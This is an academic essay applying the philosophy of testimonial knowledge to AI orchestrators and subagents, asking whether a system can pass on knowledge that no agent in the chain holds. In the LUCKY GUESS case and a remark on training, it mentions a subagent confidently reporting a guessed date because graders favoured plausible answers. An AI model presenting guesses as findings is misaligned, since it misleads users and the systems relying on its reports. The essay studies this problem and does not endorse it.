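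The two views usually agree because hearers usually understand what speakers say. They disagree about Graham's example of Inverted Alan. Alan lives at Malibu Beach, and his friend Eddie telephones from Chicago to ask about the weather. Alan's colour experience, colour concepts and colour words are all inverted without his knowing it. The sky looks yellow to him, he believes it is yellow, and he calls it "blue", his word for yellow. Eddie takes him to have said that the sky is blue, and it is. Alan neither believes nor says that the sky is blue, but Eddie would not have understood him that way if it weren't.

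Graham thinks Eddie has testimonial knowledge that the sky is blue, but Lackey disagrees because nobody told him so. Some defenders of the transmission view save it by reserving the phrase "testimonial knowledge" for knowledge that a speaker already had. Lackey asked why anyone should want two categories where a single account covers both. In *Testimonial Knowledge*, Graham asks her the same question about Eddie, whose mind works exactly as it would if Alan were an ordinary speaker.

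So far the dispute is largely over a label, since Lackey can agree that Eddie knows the colour of the sky in some other way. An example from Charlie Pelling shows a more substantial disagreement. Farmer Fred constantly worries that Randy is trespassing. He hears a rustle in the bushes, jumps to a conclusion and shouts, "Randy, you're trespassing on my land". Any wild animal might have made the noise, but this time it was Randy, who hears the shout and realises where he is. Fred's statement isn't reliable, because he would have shouted the same thing at a fox. Randy's belief is safe, because he would be unlikely to hear Fred shout this at him unless he was on Fred's land. Graham's view therefore explains why Randy knows he is trespassing, which Lackey's view has trouble explaining.

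In *Testimonial Knowledge* Graham tests three accounts on eight cases, including Fossil, Consistent Liar, Mary the astrologist, Pierre and Inverted Alan. The requirement that the speaker or someone in the chain know gives the wrong answer in seven, and he leaves the eighth open. Lackey's requirement of a reliable assertion gives the right answer in four. Requiring a belief held on a safe basis, which is how he states his own account there, gives the right answer in all eight. These results overstate his lead over Lackey, because Graham chose the cases and decided what the right answers were, and because two of her four failures, Pierre's and a similar one about newspapers, are cases that her condition about the surroundings is meant to handle. Graham notes that this condition may commit her to something like his own view.

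Critics have asked whether the examples show that words matter rather than minds. According to a review of Lackey's 2008 book *Learning from Words*, she overstates the shift of focus from minds to words, since the hearer's mind plainly matters. Jäger and Shackel argue that the speaker's mind matters too, because testimony normally works by revealing what she thinks. Stella's pupils wrongly assume that she believes the lesson. If they found out that she doesn't, they could still learn from her, but only if they also thought her a reliable reporter of scientific findings. This is a fair description of how hearers come to believe things, but a speaker's mind can matter in that way even if she doesn't have to know that what she says is true.

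### Fossils and flood counts

In COPIED CLAIM, a subagent repeats the hydrologist's height for the flood of 1953, possibly without believing it. The case parallels Creationist Teacher, with a page in place of Stella's books. Lackey and Graham ask whether the subagent would as readily have passed on a wrong height, so neither needs to settle whether it believes anything. If it would have, then on both views the orchestrator doesn't know the height, even though the hydrologist did.

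NEW RESULT parallels Fossil. The subagent discovers the count of 212 days and reports it without believing it. If the children in Fossil know about the extinct creature, the orchestrator seems to know the count.

The comparison with Mr Jones is weak in one important way, because the subagent didn't check its result. Mr Jones understands fossils, and he examined the evidence and would have noticed if it had supported something else. The reliability of the subagent's report comes from the program and from accurate copying of the program's output. If the subagent wrote the program, it matters how easily it might have written a bad one, such as one that counted missing readings as zero. If it arrived at a sound program by luck, the orchestrator would be in much the same position as the woman who happened to pick the working thermometer.

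Safety is also hard to apply here because a count is arithmetic. Given those sixty years of readings, the answer had to be 212. Graham discusses the same difficulty with sums. If someone tosses a coin and concludes that 14 + 27 = 41, their belief could not have been false, but the method is unsafe because it could easily have led to a false answer to another question. The test for the subagent is therefore whether its method would have given right counts for other readings and other questions.

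The subagent also lacks the belief for a different reason. It has not considered the matter, whereas Stella, Mr Jones and the physicists have considered the evidence and refuse to believe what it shows. This difference makes NEW RESULT a poorer fit for the pattern Carter and Nickel describe, in which the speaker has unusual standards of evidence. It also makes Kelp's objection harder to raise, because a subagent that never weighed the evidence has not recognised it as sufficient.

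JOINED PIECES changes less, since its last step is still an inference. But neither subagent has to know what it reported about Mill Lane, so long as each report is reliable. Where Graham and Lackey locate the reliability matters in practice here. Suppose the subagent wrote "the town's only school", meaning the only secondary school, and the orchestrator took it to mean the only school of any kind. The statement, as the subagent meant it, may be reliable. On Graham's view, the orchestrator's reading of reports must also be reliable, so the misreading counts directly against the orchestrator's belief.

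Both views agree with the transmission view that the orchestrator in LUCKY GUESS doesn't know the date. A subagent told to give a year may give one regardless of what it finds. Audi saw the same danger in a teacher who would teach anything the school required.

If the subagent that guessed the year also counted the days, it resembles Mary, who sometimes looks out of the window and sometimes consults her tables, and who reports both in the same words. According to Peacocke and Graham, her friend doesn't learn about the rain even on a day when she looked. By the same reasoning, the orchestrator might not know that the river was above the mark on 212 days, even though the program was sound. A critic of the transmission view can avoid this result by judging the subagent's computed figures separately from its guesses. But the orchestrator can't tell the two apart, and would have believed a guessed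 count just as readily.

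## Knowledge spread across the chain

Mr Jones, the creationist teacher in the Fossil case, doesn't believe what he tells his class, but he understands fossils and has examined this one. A defender of the transmission view can therefore concede that his pupils learn something nobody knew. On this middle position, no speaker has to know the claim, but the evidence and understanding needed to know it must be somewhere in the chain.

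Philosophers disagree about what the materials are, and Graham and Bachman describe three proposals. The speaker might have to be in a position to know, which means having everything that knowledge takes except the belief. She might need only justification for the claim, as Stephen Wright proposes. This requires less, since the woman with the lucky thermometer has justification for her belief about her temperature but isn't in a position to know it. Or several people might hold the supporting knowledge between them, as Tyler Burge suggested in 2013.

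### Grounds the speaker does not use

In *The Nature of Testimonial Justification*, Wright (2014) starts from the point that knowing something requires believing it, but a person can have justification for a claim she doesn't believe. Suppose two equally good witnesses tell you the same thing, and only one convinces you. Your belief rests on that witness's word. The other's word gives you justification too, but it supports your belief only if you come to base the belief on it. Philosophers call this unused support propositional justification.

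Mr Jones has propositional justification for what he tells his class. Wright holds that he passes this justification on to the children, who believe him and so come to know. On this account, testimony generates knowledge, since nobody in the chain knew about the creature before, but it doesn't generate justification. This is roughly the reverse of Audi's view. Because Wright concedes that testimony can generate knowledge, he defends neither the necessity principle nor the chain principle. He keeps only the idea that when a hearer takes a speaker's word, the support for her belief must come from someone who already had that support.

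Suppose a man sees good evidence that his wife is having an affair, ignores it, and then believes in the affair because a fortune-teller told him. The evidence does nothing to justify his belief, but Wright argues that he is still better placed than someone with no evidence, because he could form a justified belief by basing it on what he saw. If he repeats the fortune-teller's story to a friend, though, the friend gains nothing from the evidence the man ignored. To pass on justification, a speaker must make the claim because of her grounds, and Graham and Bachman include this condition when they describe Wright's view. Mr Jones meets it, since he says what he does because of the fossil.

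The condition matters when a system has the right evidence but doesn't use it. In LUCKY GUESS, one subagent guesses that the flood wall opened in 1961. Suppose another subagent had saved the town's records to a file that nobody opened. The system would then contain excellent evidence for the date, but the orchestrator still wouldn't know the date, because the guess didn't come from that evidence.

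In *Knowledge Transmission*, Wright thinks that a hearer believes a speaker through some assumption, such as that the speaker has good grounds, and that this assumption determines the grounds of her belief. On this view, if the assumption is false, she doesn't gain knowledge. Keren (2019), in a review of the book, points out that this principle is controversial and that Fricker's argument for the necessity principle relies on much the same one, so Wright has to explain why it doesn't lead him to Fricker's conclusion.

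NEW RESULT illustrates the difficulty, because the subagent reports the count of 212 days without believing it. If the orchestrator assumes that the subagent knows the count, it is wrong, but if it assumes only that the subagent has good grounds for the count, it may be right. It would be strange if the orchestrator's knowledge of the river depended on which of these it assumed.

Wright's theory does better with claims that travel in a circle. Suppose the orchestrator tells the subagent, without evidence, that the wall opened in 1961, and the subagent trusts it and reports the date back. The orchestrator has no more reason to believe the date than before, even if this subagent is usually right. According to Keren, Wright uses circular cases against theories that count only the hearer's own reasons. On those theories, a hearer with good reason to trust the speaker would gain support for her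 own guess by hearing it repeated back to her. If she can gain only grounds that someone in the chain had, she gains nothing.

### Work that no one person commands

In his essay collection *Cognition through Understanding*, Burge responded to Fossil in a postscript to his 1993 paper "Content Preservation". In a passage that Carter and Nickel quote, he says that the pupils' knowledge "resides, collectively, in the antecedent chain". Scientists know what fossils of this kind show, and Mr Jones knows what he found and where. Nobody in the chain believes the conclusion, but together they have what supports it. Burge compares this to mathematical proofs and scientific explanations, which people often produce together although "no individual has full control" of the result.

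Carter and Nickel worry that this is dogmatic. If no individual in the chain knows the claim, we need a reason to say that the chain as a whole knows it, other than that saying so preserves the principle. They point out that a scientific instrument can give its readings in ordinary language, and its users can learn from them, without our having to say that the instrument knows anything. They ask why human testimony should be different.

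The best answer to them comes from research that is too large for one person. A project may need more kinds of expertise than anyone has and more work than fits into a lifetime, and Wright cites John Hardwig's papers of 1985 and 1991 for real examples. Hardwig uses the term epistemic dependence for a researcher's reliance on colleagues for evidence that she doesn't have herself. A theorem's proof might have five parts, each by a specialist who can't follow the other four. Together they would have proved a theorem that none of them could have proved alone. Mathematicians need to allow for divided support to explain this, whatever they think about testimony, so the idea isn't just a device for saving a principle.

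However, the example doesn't show that a group can know something that none of its members knows. Each specialist can come to know the theorem partly by trusting the other four. This satisfies the chain principle and conflicts only with the stricter wording, which requires the first speaker to know the claim by some means other than testimony, as none of the five does.

Collective knowledge would explain more if none of the five believed the theorem. In the Grant Scholars case, three religious physicists confirm the existence of a particle they can't believe in. But each physicist ran the experiment and has all the group's evidence, so it is simpler to say that each of them was in a position to know.

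According to Carter and Nickel, Burge treats people differently from instruments because the reliability of human testimony depends on the rational capacities with which people understand one another. A defender could add that instruments depend on knowledge too, since the makers of a thermometer knew how to build one that worked. But neither point shows that anyone in the chain knew today's temperature before someone read the thermometer. Carter and Nickel are right that a hearer can gain knowledge the chain did not already contain, though someone's knowledge may still help to explain why she can rely on the report.

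### Support from outside the chain

In an example from Pelling, Farmer Fred hears a rustle and shouts that Randy is trespassing. Fred's land extends much further than his voice carries, so anyone who can hear him is on it. Fred has little justification for his claim and isn't in a position to know it, yet Randy seems to learn it from him.

The safety of Randy's belief depends on the size of the farm, not on what anyone knows about it. A defender of the middle position might still look for the materials in what Fred knows about his farm. Fred presumably knows that his voice doesn't reach the boundary, and Randy knows that he can hear it, which together imply that Randy is on Fred's land. But Fred's knowledge wasn't why he shouted, and Randy didn't reason from it. Randy's belief would be just as safe if Fred had no idea how far his land extends.

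Madison (2020), in *On the Possibility of Knowledge Through Unsafe Testimony*, rejects the example. Madison argues that if Randy's belief rests only on Fred's words, it is unsafe, because Fred might have shouted near the boundary and Randy might have heard him from the other side. The belief becomes safe if we hold fixed where the two men are standing and how loudly Fred shouts, but then it depends partly on things other than testimony.

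The first objection fails if Fred never goes near his boundary. The second would apply to far more than this example, because whether a belief is safe nearly always depends on the surroundings. Madison accepts that on so strict a standard there may be no purely testimonial knowledge, and therefore recommends a more liberal standard, on which testimony need supply only part of what makes the belief knowledge. By that standard Randy's knowledge is testimonial, and the example counts against the middle position. Graham and Bachman note that the position also has trouble with Consistent Liar and Inverted Alan, in which speakers convey truths to their hearers despite having false beliefs themselves.

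In another example, by Sanford Goldberg, Frank pours away his leftover milk every morning and puts the empty carton back in the fridge until noon. His guest Mary sees the carton and tells her son Sonny that there is milk. She is right only because Frank forgot to pour the milk away today. Frank, who knows there is milk, is in the kitchen and would have corrected her if the carton had been empty. Goldberg thinks that Sonny's belief is safe and Mary's statement isn't. If so, Frank supports Sonny's belief without having told anyone anything.

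Madison replies that Frank's presence makes Mary's statement safe as well, because Mary would have withdrawn it if it had been false. Lackey objects that Sonny's belief becomes safe only after Frank has had time to speak up. Her objection is relevant to agents that check other agents' work, such as the citation agent in Anthropic's research system. If the citation agent would catch a false claim, it may protect the user, but the lead agent has already relied on the claim before the check.

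### Is access to a source enough, or even necessary?

Fred could at least have walked over to the bushes and looked. Horvath (2008), in *Testimony, Transmission, and Safety*, considers a principle weak enough to allow for this, on which nobody can learn something through testimony unless someone in the chain has had access to a reliable source about it other than testimony. He motivates it with a country of blind people who tell each other everything they know but will never learn that blood is red.

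This principle still holds in the belief-gap cases. Horvath imagines René, a philosopher convinced that an evil demon creates everything he seems to see. René looks over a wall and describes a football match to John, who is too short to see it. René believes none of his own description, but his excellent eyesight gives him a source for it, and John learns what happened.

Horvath then argues that even access to a source isn't necessary. In the example, Peter tells people only truths. One day a cosmic event that will never recur causes him to say in Thomas's living room, "Sound waves with frequencies between 20 Hz and 20 kHz occur." Thomas believes it on Peter's word. Human speech consists of sound waves in that range, so saying the sentence makes it true.

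Horvath sets two conditions for Thomas's belief to be safe. First, the belief must be true in nearby situations where Thomas forms it in the same way. Second, any other belief he might easily have formed in that way must also be true. The second condition excludes lucky guesses in arithmetic, such as Graham's sum settled by a coin toss. Thomas's belief meets the first condition because Peter's sentence guarantees its own truth. It meets the second because Peter is otherwise truthful and the event is too rare to have easily made him say anything else. Horvath concludes that we must either accept that Thomas knows or give up a very good theory of knowledge.

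The example doesn't succeed as it stands, because Peter can presumably hear, and hearing gives knowledge about sound without testimony. Horvath could fix this by making Peter deaf. A harder problem is that Peter doesn't seem to have told Thomas anything, since the event produced the words and Peter didn't mean to inform anyone. Graham might not object, since he would let a hearer learn from wind that happened to sound like a sentence, but someone who accepts the wind example has little need for the one about Peter.

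Horvath also leaves out a third option, which is to accept that knowledge must be safe but deny that a safe, true belief is always knowledge. Horvath considers requiring justification as well, and says that Thomas could meet this requirement if he had found Peter reliable in the past. But Peter's record concerns what he says when he is speaking for himself, and this time he wasn't. Thomas is right only because the event happened to produce a sentence that made itself true. This looks like luck, even if the event is too rare to count as luck under Horvath's conditions.

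Horvath thinks that the access principle holds in almost every real case, and that people mistake what is typical for what is necessary. This is a sensible view of the middle position as a whole, though Fred's shout supports it better than Peter's sentence does. When people learn from testimony, someone in the chain nearly always has grounds for the claim, but a safe belief can sometimes get its safety from another source.

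### Who knows what happened to the school?

In JOINED PIECES, the orchestrator concludes from two subagents' reports about Mill Lane that the flood of 1953 destroyed the town's only school. People might make three different claims about this case: that the orchestrator came to know about the school by inference, that the whole system knows it, or that the system knew it before anyone drew the conclusion.

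Everyone in the dispute can accept that the orchestrator comes to know its conclusion by inference, provided that models can know things and that its premises are good enough. But the inference leaves more room for error than it seems to. The two reports might refer to different Mill Lanes, and even if the school stood there that year, it might not have been there on the day of the flood.

To say that the whole system knows something, we need an account of how groups know things. *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026), a master's thesis, sets out two accounts of group understanding that can be adapted to knowledge. On the deflationary account, a group understands something if and only if all or most of its members do. On the inflationary account, a group's understanding doesn't depend solely on whether its members understand.

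On the deflationary account, adapted to knowledge, the system doesn't know what happened to the school even after the orchestrator draws the conclusion, because only one of the three models knows. The inflationary account might allow that the system knows, since the orchestrator answers for it, much as a company can know something through the employee responsible for that matter. But if the system knows only because the orchestrator does, calling the system a knower adds little to saying that the orchestrator knows.

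DuVall argues that language models can't contribute to group understanding on either account, because they don't understand anything themselves and can't recognise that they depend on other members, which DuVall thinks the inflationary account requires. Subagents do seem poorly equipped to recognise this, given how little context they start with. But recognising one's dependence seems less important for knowledge than for understanding. The five-part theorem would still be proved if one of the specialists thought she was working alone.

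The claim that the system already knew is the hardest to defend. It is true in one sense used by logicians, who say that a group has distributed knowledge of whatever follows from everything its members know, taken together. In this sense the two subagents knew about the school as soon as each had found its own piece. But the people who kept the river gauge would also have known that the river was high on 212 days, although nobody had counted them. A group can have this kind of knowledge without anyone working out the answer, so it doesn't explain how anyone learned it.

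Wright takes a similar example from Alvin Plantinga. You know the shape of Australia's north and south coasts, and someone else knows the shape of the east and west coasts. When you tell each other, you both learn the shape of the whole coast. Before that, neither of you knew it, and there is little reason to say that the two of you knew it together. Likewise, if a user had asked about the school before the orchestrator had both reports, no part of the system could have given an answer based on the evidence. Burge's view doesn't require us to say otherwise, because people who write a proof together have already combined its parts, even if none of them can follow them all.

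### The other relay cases

Every version of the middle position can easily handle COPIED CLAIM, in which a subagent repeats a hydrologist's figure for the height of the flood. The hydrologist knew the height, and Wright allows that justification can pass from a source to a hearer even if the speaker between them doesn't believe what she passes on. In LUCKY GUESS the subagent had no grounds for the date, so the orchestrator doesn't know it.

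The middle position works best in NEW RESULT. The people who kept the gauge knew the level on each day, and the subagent had the readings, a sound program and its output. If the subagent also had good reason to think the program sound, it was in a position to know the count and could give the orchestrator its grounds without believing the result. Otherwise, its grounds were incomplete. Lackey and Graham differ here because they would ask only whether the subagent might easily have used a bad program. A model that reliably writes good programs could pass that test without having any reason to trust its own work.

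Burge's version, unlike the others, depends on someone having read the gauge. Suppose the gauge had recorded its readings automatically and nobody had ever looked at them. Then nobody knew the river's level on any of those days, so the chain had no collective knowledge of the separate readings. Burge would have to treat the gauge as a knower or deny that the orchestrator learns the count from the subagent's word. Wright could still say that the orchestrator knows the count, as long as the subagent had good reason to trust both the gauge and the program.

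## The subagent's report is not testimony

People learn how high a river is by reading a gauge, but nobody thinks the gauge testifies, and philosophers don't ask whether it knew the height first. The subagent that counted the days of high water in NEW RESULT may be like the gauge. The necessity and chain principles set conditions on what a hearer can learn from testimony. If subagents never testify, both principles could be true without applying to their reports, and the count of 212 days would not be a counterexample to either.

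Anyone who takes this position has to explain two kinds of report. A subagent that copies a sentence from a web page resembles a messenger, while one that runs a program and returns the output resembles a measuring instrument.

### Messengers

Carter and Nickel call the earlier example of Rupert's son and the router "Phone Message". In it, Rupert knows that the call centre gives reliable information, and the boy accurately repeats what he hears. They suggest that a defender of the necessity principle can class the boy's report as hearsay, which they define as passing on another person's words without independently judging whether the message is reliable. Testimony, by contrast, comes from someone with expertise who understands a claim and knowingly offers it for the hearer to adopt.

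This contrast counts too much ordinary talk as hearsay. A woman who hears on the radio that a bridge is shut and mentions it to her neighbour hasn't judged for herself whether the station is reliable, but most people would say that she told him about the bridge. A defender of the contrast could make understanding the only test, since she understands the news and the boy doesn't understand his message. Whether a subagent is a messenger would then depend on whether language models understand what they write, which is no easier to settle than whether they believe it.

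Treating the subagent as a messenger fits when it quotes a page it was told to open, and fits less well the more it selects and rewrites. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) describes a phone reading aloud a text message from the author's brother. Freiman counts this as the brother's testimony, because the brother thought of the content and sent it. In COPIED CLAIM, the hydrologist wrote that the flood crested at 4.2 metres, but the subagent picked the page and the sentence. If three pages gave three different heights, the orchestrator would be relying on the subagent's choice as well as on the hydrologist.

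Sebastian Kletzl proposed another way to treat a speaker as a go-between, which Carter and Nickel discuss. Someone lecturing on Plato's *Parmenides* may say "Parmenides holds that p" in one sentence and simply "p" in the next, but she is talking about the dialogue both times. Kletzl thinks Stella, the creationist teacher, is doing the same. If asked to justify what she says about evolution, she would point to the biologists, so her real claim, which she believes and knows, is that according to the biologists, humans evolved from *Homo erectus*.

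Carter and Nickel reply that pupils in a science class take the teacher to be talking about the world, and that she knows this and adds no qualification. The same reply applies to COPIED CLAIM, because an orchestrator that receives "the flood crested at 4.2 metres" has no sign that the sentence means "according to a page, the flood crested at 4.2 metres". Kletzl's proposal also doesn't help with NEW RESULT, where the subagent has no earlier author to report.

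### Instruments that report in sentences

Carter and Nickel's comparison with instruments that report in ordinary language fits NEW RESULT much better. The number in the subagent's report depends, through the program, on the gauge readings, just as the number on a gauge depends on the water.

People still have to meet certain conditions to learn from an instrument, and philosophers disagree about what these are. *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) describes several accounts. Keith Lehrer holds that the user must accept that the instrument is trustworthy, have a trustworthy basis for evaluating its output, and be able to answer possible objections. Ernest Sosa thinks the user needs some rational basis for relying on it, which she can build through repeated use. Alan Millar compares reading an instrument to recognising something by sight. A driver can tell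 from the fuel gauge that the tank is half full because the fuel causes the reading and she can recognise what such readings indicate.

On Lehrer's account, the orchestrator doesn't know the count, because it could not answer someone who asked whether the program had treated missing readings as zero. The summary doesn't mention the program. On Sosa's account it might know, if it had relied on many similar counts and they had turned out right. Millar's account is harder to apply. The readings did cause the number, but the orchestrator would have to recognise the sentence as the kind that sound programs produce, and a sentence reporting a guessed count would look the same.

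A good reason to think that the idea of an instrument doesn't fit systems that talk is that a thermometer measures only one thing. Someone who has checked it at several temperatures has good grounds for trusting it at others in between. A subagent may report a count, a date and the location of a school in the same paragraph, and its record with counts gives the orchestrator little evidence about its dates. Fricker's mechanic, who was right about cars and wrong about directions, posed the same problem. Freiman gives a different reason, which is that philosophers who write about instruments assess the device and the user's senses rather than the content of what the user learns. This isn't very persuasive, since a display that shows "50 degrees" also has content.

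Calling the subagent an instrument therefore avoids the necessity principle, but it means the orchestrator needs grounds for trusting each kind of output. Carter and Nickel note that many philosophers think hearers may accept what speakers tell them by default, without first collecting evidence that the speakers are reliable. Few would extend this to instruments.

### Using a speaker as a sign

Defenders of the necessity principle can argue similarly about people. They can accept that the children in Fossil learn about the extinct creature, but say that they learn by treating the teacher's words as a sign of the facts, much as they might read a gauge, rather than by taking his word.

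Hearers sometimes learn from a speaker without relying on what the speaker said. In an example Graham takes from Sanford Goldberg, Susan has learned that Phillip, one of her patients, is cheerful on every sunny day and on no others. He arrives cheerful and remarks on the sunshine. She believes that it is sunny because of his mood, not because he said so. Graham concludes that her belief doesn't rest on testimony. For it to do so, she would have to represent Phillip as having said that it was sunny, and that representation would have to produce or sustain her belief because she relied on it.

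Unlike Susan, the children in Fossil understand Mr Jones as telling them something and believe it because he told them. Graham answers the sign reply by arguing that a hearer's psychology doesn't change when only the speaker does. A class with a sincere teacher would differ from Mr Jones's class only in whether the teacher believes what he says, so if those children take their teacher's word, Mr Jones's pupils take his too.

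Christopher Green has extended this reasoning to machines. As Freiman reports, he argues that beliefs people get from talking machines are testimony-based, because they have the same content and standing as beliefs from human speakers, and the hearer forms them with the same ability and has the same experience. Freiman objects that this would credit machines with intentions and responsibility. That doesn't follow, because Green's reasons concern the hearer and leave open what, if anything, goes on in the machine.

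Fricker denies that machines testify. She calls automated station announcements, which sound like a person making statements, "fake testimony". But she also accepts that a traveller who learns that a machine made the announcement still has the same basis for believing it. If so, that basis can't have depended on a speaker who knew the train times. Fricker can reply that the traveller was relying on the railway company all along, since it has good reason to get its announcements right. An orchestrator that has read nothing about how its subagents perform lacks that kind of background knowledge.

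Graham's answer shows that the children reason as ordinary hearers do, but it may not show that they have received testimony. Graham's *Testimony as Speech Act, Testimony as Source* describes beliefs based on testimony as resting on a "Gricean handshake", named after the philosopher Paul Grice, in which a speaker offers a belief, or a reason for one, by making a statement. A handshake takes two people, so someone who shakes a very good artificial hand hasn't shaken hands with anybody, even if she notices nothing odd. By the same reasoning, an orchestrator might treat a subagent's report exactly as it would treat a person's and still not have received testimony. This would be a reason to classify its belief differently, but it wouldn't make the report any more or less likely to be true.

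### Whether a model can testify

Freiman's 2024 paper traces the usual refusal to call machines testifiers to three assumptions based on human speakers: a testifier must intend to testify, must be assessable as a rational and responsible agent, and must be someone a hearer can trust in the full sense, in which trust can be betrayed. Even Lackey writes that testimonial beliefs come from persons, though her definition of testimony allows for cases where the hearer reasonably takes an act of communication as conveying information.

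Some of these assumptions are doubtful even for people. Readers learn from Sylvia Plath's diaries, published after her death, though she may never have intended anyone to learn from them. Freiman mentions this example of Lackey's but still reserves the concept of testimony for humans. He adds a new concept, "AI-testimony", for output that expresses a claim, that an AI generates and delivers with no other human directly involved, and that strikes the hearer much as a human's testimony would.

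His definition covers only human hearers, so it applies to the user who reads the final answer but not to an orchestrator. It is also far too generous, because as Freiman words it, a person obtains knowledge by AI-testimony if the output meets those conditions and is true. The guessed date in LUCKY GUESS would meet them all, so the user would count as knowing when the flood wall opened. Freiman was probably trying to define a category rather than to say when people in it have knowledge, but the condition he leaves out is the one in dispute. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, accepts that AI can testify and argues that Freiman's separate category of "quasi-testimony" is unnecessary.

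Baggio's *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems* gives the most developed argument on the other side. It compares the creationist teacher, and a similar teacher who denies that people are warming the climate, with HealthBot-X, an imaginary medical system that has no beliefs. In the example, a man named Tom has had muscle weakness, pain and episodes of paralysis for more than five years, and no specialist can explain them. His partner enters his symptoms, scans and history into HealthBot-X, which suggests that he might have stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends an antibody test. Tom's doctors review the suggestion and confirm the diagnosis.

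Baggio argues that the cases have the same structure. In each, a source lacks the knowledge, and a hearer with a reason to accept what the source provides forms beliefs from it and gains knowledge or understanding. The sources could even change places, with HealthBot-X giving the biology lesson and a teacher with the right abilities working out Tom's diagnosis without believing it. If the teacher can give her pupils knowledge that she lacks, Baggio sees no reason to deny that the system can too.

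One of the three objections Baggio answers is that the source is only a conduit, and that the pupils really learn from the textbook and the doctors from the antibody test. Baggio, following Lackey, replies that someone who rejected evolution could have written the textbook. The test results need interpreting, and a laboratory technician who distrusted modern medicine could interpret them well. The doctors also might never have ordered the test without the system.

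The last reply shows that HealthBot-X was useful, but not that the doctors learned the diagnosis by taking its word for it. HealthBot-X suggested only that Tom *might* have the disorder, and the doctors reviewed its reasoning and confirmed the diagnosis before treating him. They may have learned from the system that the test was worth doing. The creationist teacher's pupils, who check nothing, are a much clearer case of learning from another's word, and so is the orchestrator in NEW RESULT.

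Another objection is that the hearers don't gain knowledge at all. Baggio replies that a speaker who relied on the same sources and believed them would plainly give her hearers knowledge, so the disbelieving speaker and the machine must do so too. A defender of the necessity principle won't accept that step because she thinks the speaker's belief makes the difference, so the reply will persuade only those who already doubt that it does.

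The remaining objection is that HealthBot-X doesn't testify. Baggio thinks the requirements of intention and trust are open to dispute, so the important question is whether a machine can be assessed. He adapts an idea from Graham. Nobody blames a heart for failing, but people can assess whether it pumps blood normally and reliably, because pumping blood is its function. They can likewise assess whether a diagnostic system gives accurate answers consistently and according to its specification.

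That is true, but a fuel gauge also has a function, so someone who thinks subagents are instruments can accept the whole comparison. Baggio adds that a genuine source must have learned by a process that reliably tracks the truth, which excludes cases such as slime moulds that find their way around obstacles. But then the account depends mostly on reliability, which matters just as much for instruments.

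The function of a subagent's reports is also unclear. On the account Baggio borrows, a trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait exists. If training favoured answers because graders liked them, a confident, plausible date could fulfil the subagent's function even when the subagent had guessed it.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, recommends leaving the definitions alone. He presumes that present AI systems lack mental states, though he acknowledges that some philosophers disagree, and proposes answering particular questions by treating these systems as if they were human testifiers, as scientists use one thing as a model of another. This works well when the two are alike in the respects that matter. For instance, treating a subagent as a hurried research assistant may be a good way to decide how closely to check its work. But the comparison can't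 show whether the orchestrator needs a source that knows, because the imagined assistant has beliefs and the subagent may have none.

### Subagents without beliefs

The relay cases assume that a model can believe one claim and not another. Whether a model believes a claim depends on the definition of belief. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapt five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models, and most of them require belief. On their lenient definition of belief, a model believes a claim if it gives that claim high confidence compared with the alternatives. On their strict one, it must also believe everything that follows from the claim and nothing that contradicts it.

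On the lenient definition, the subagent in NEW RESULT probably believes that the count is 212 because it has just read that number in the program's output. It may then know the count and pass it on in the ordinary way. On the strict definition, hardly any model believes anything, but hardly any person does either, since nobody believes every consequence of what they believe. Fierro and colleagues surveyed about a hundred people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. The two professions preferred different definitions of knowledge, and the respondents disagreed about when a model can be said to know something.

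If subagents have no beliefs but the orchestrator does, then no subagent knows anything, and every report is at best a belief-gap case. Under the necessity principle, the orchestrator can never learn anything by taking a subagent's word, whether the subagent read the town's records or made up the date.

This undermines an argument for the chain principle. When one subagent found the date of the flood wall in the records and another guessed it, the natural explanation for why the first report was better was that only the first subagent knew the date. If subagents have no beliefs, neither of them knew it. Defenders of the principle can still reply that the clerk who kept the records knew the date. But if one subagent gets 212 from a sound program and another guesses 212, no one behind either report knows the answer. The first report is still clearly better, so its advantage must come from something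 other than knowledge.

Wright's account has a problem too. He thinks a speaker can pass on justification that she doesn't use herself, as Mr Jones does. But Mr Jones could have believed in his extinct creature if he had been willing to follow the evidence. A subagent that can't believe anything can't base a belief on its evidence, so it is doubtful that it has any justification to pass on. Lackey and Graham don't face this problem, because they ask only whether the report, or the hearer's understanding of it, could easily have been wrong.

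In COPIED CLAIM, the orchestrator can know the height of the flood under the chain principle, since the hydrologist knew it. Under the necessity principle, it can know the height only if the subagent is just a messenger and the orchestrator is taking the hydrologist's word. In NEW RESULT, the orchestrator is the first agent that could know the count. If it does know the count on the subagent's word, both principles are false, and the defender can no longer reply that a more careful subagent would have known the count before passing it on. In JOINED PIECES, the orchestrator knows its premises about Mill Lane under the chain principle if the people who wrote the original pages knew them. It then works out for itself what happened to the school. Under the necessity principle, it knows neither premise, at least on the subagents' word. LUCKY GUESS isn't a belief-gap case, because the subagent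 had no evidence for the date it guessed.

### The reader as the first to know

If the orchestrator has no beliefs either, nothing inside the system knows anything, and the first person who could know a new result is the user who reads the final answer. The exchange between subagent and orchestrator has no hearer who could learn anything, so it is part of the machinery, like the movement of the liquid inside a thermometer. On this view, the strongest form of the instrument position, a chain of agents can give someone knowledge that none of the agents had, and this is no more puzzling than learning one's temperature from a thermometer.

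In COPIED CLAIM, the hydrologist knew the height before the user did. Under the chain principle, the hydrologist's knowledge can reach the user through two models that have none. Under the necessity principle, the user must take the hydrologist's word, which is much easier if the answer names the hydrologist than if it only states the height. In NEW RESULT, the user may be the first person to know how many days the river was above the flood mark. If the answer is testimony, both principles are false. If it is an instrument's output, both may be true, but the user needs good grounds for trusting it.

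JOINED PIECES changes the most. If the orchestrator could have beliefs, a defender of the transmission view could say that it inferred that the flood destroyed the school, came to know it and told the user. Without beliefs, it has drawn no conclusion that it could know. One person may have written about the flood on Mill Lane and another about the school, but neither had put the two facts together. The user reads that the flood destroyed the school and, if all is well, knows it, although nobody earlier in the chain did. The transmission view could easily accommodate the case before, but now the case is a counterexample to the chain principle, unless the view's defenders also deny that the final answer is testimony. The case is hard for Burge as well, since people in the chain had the pieces but a system without beliefs joined them.

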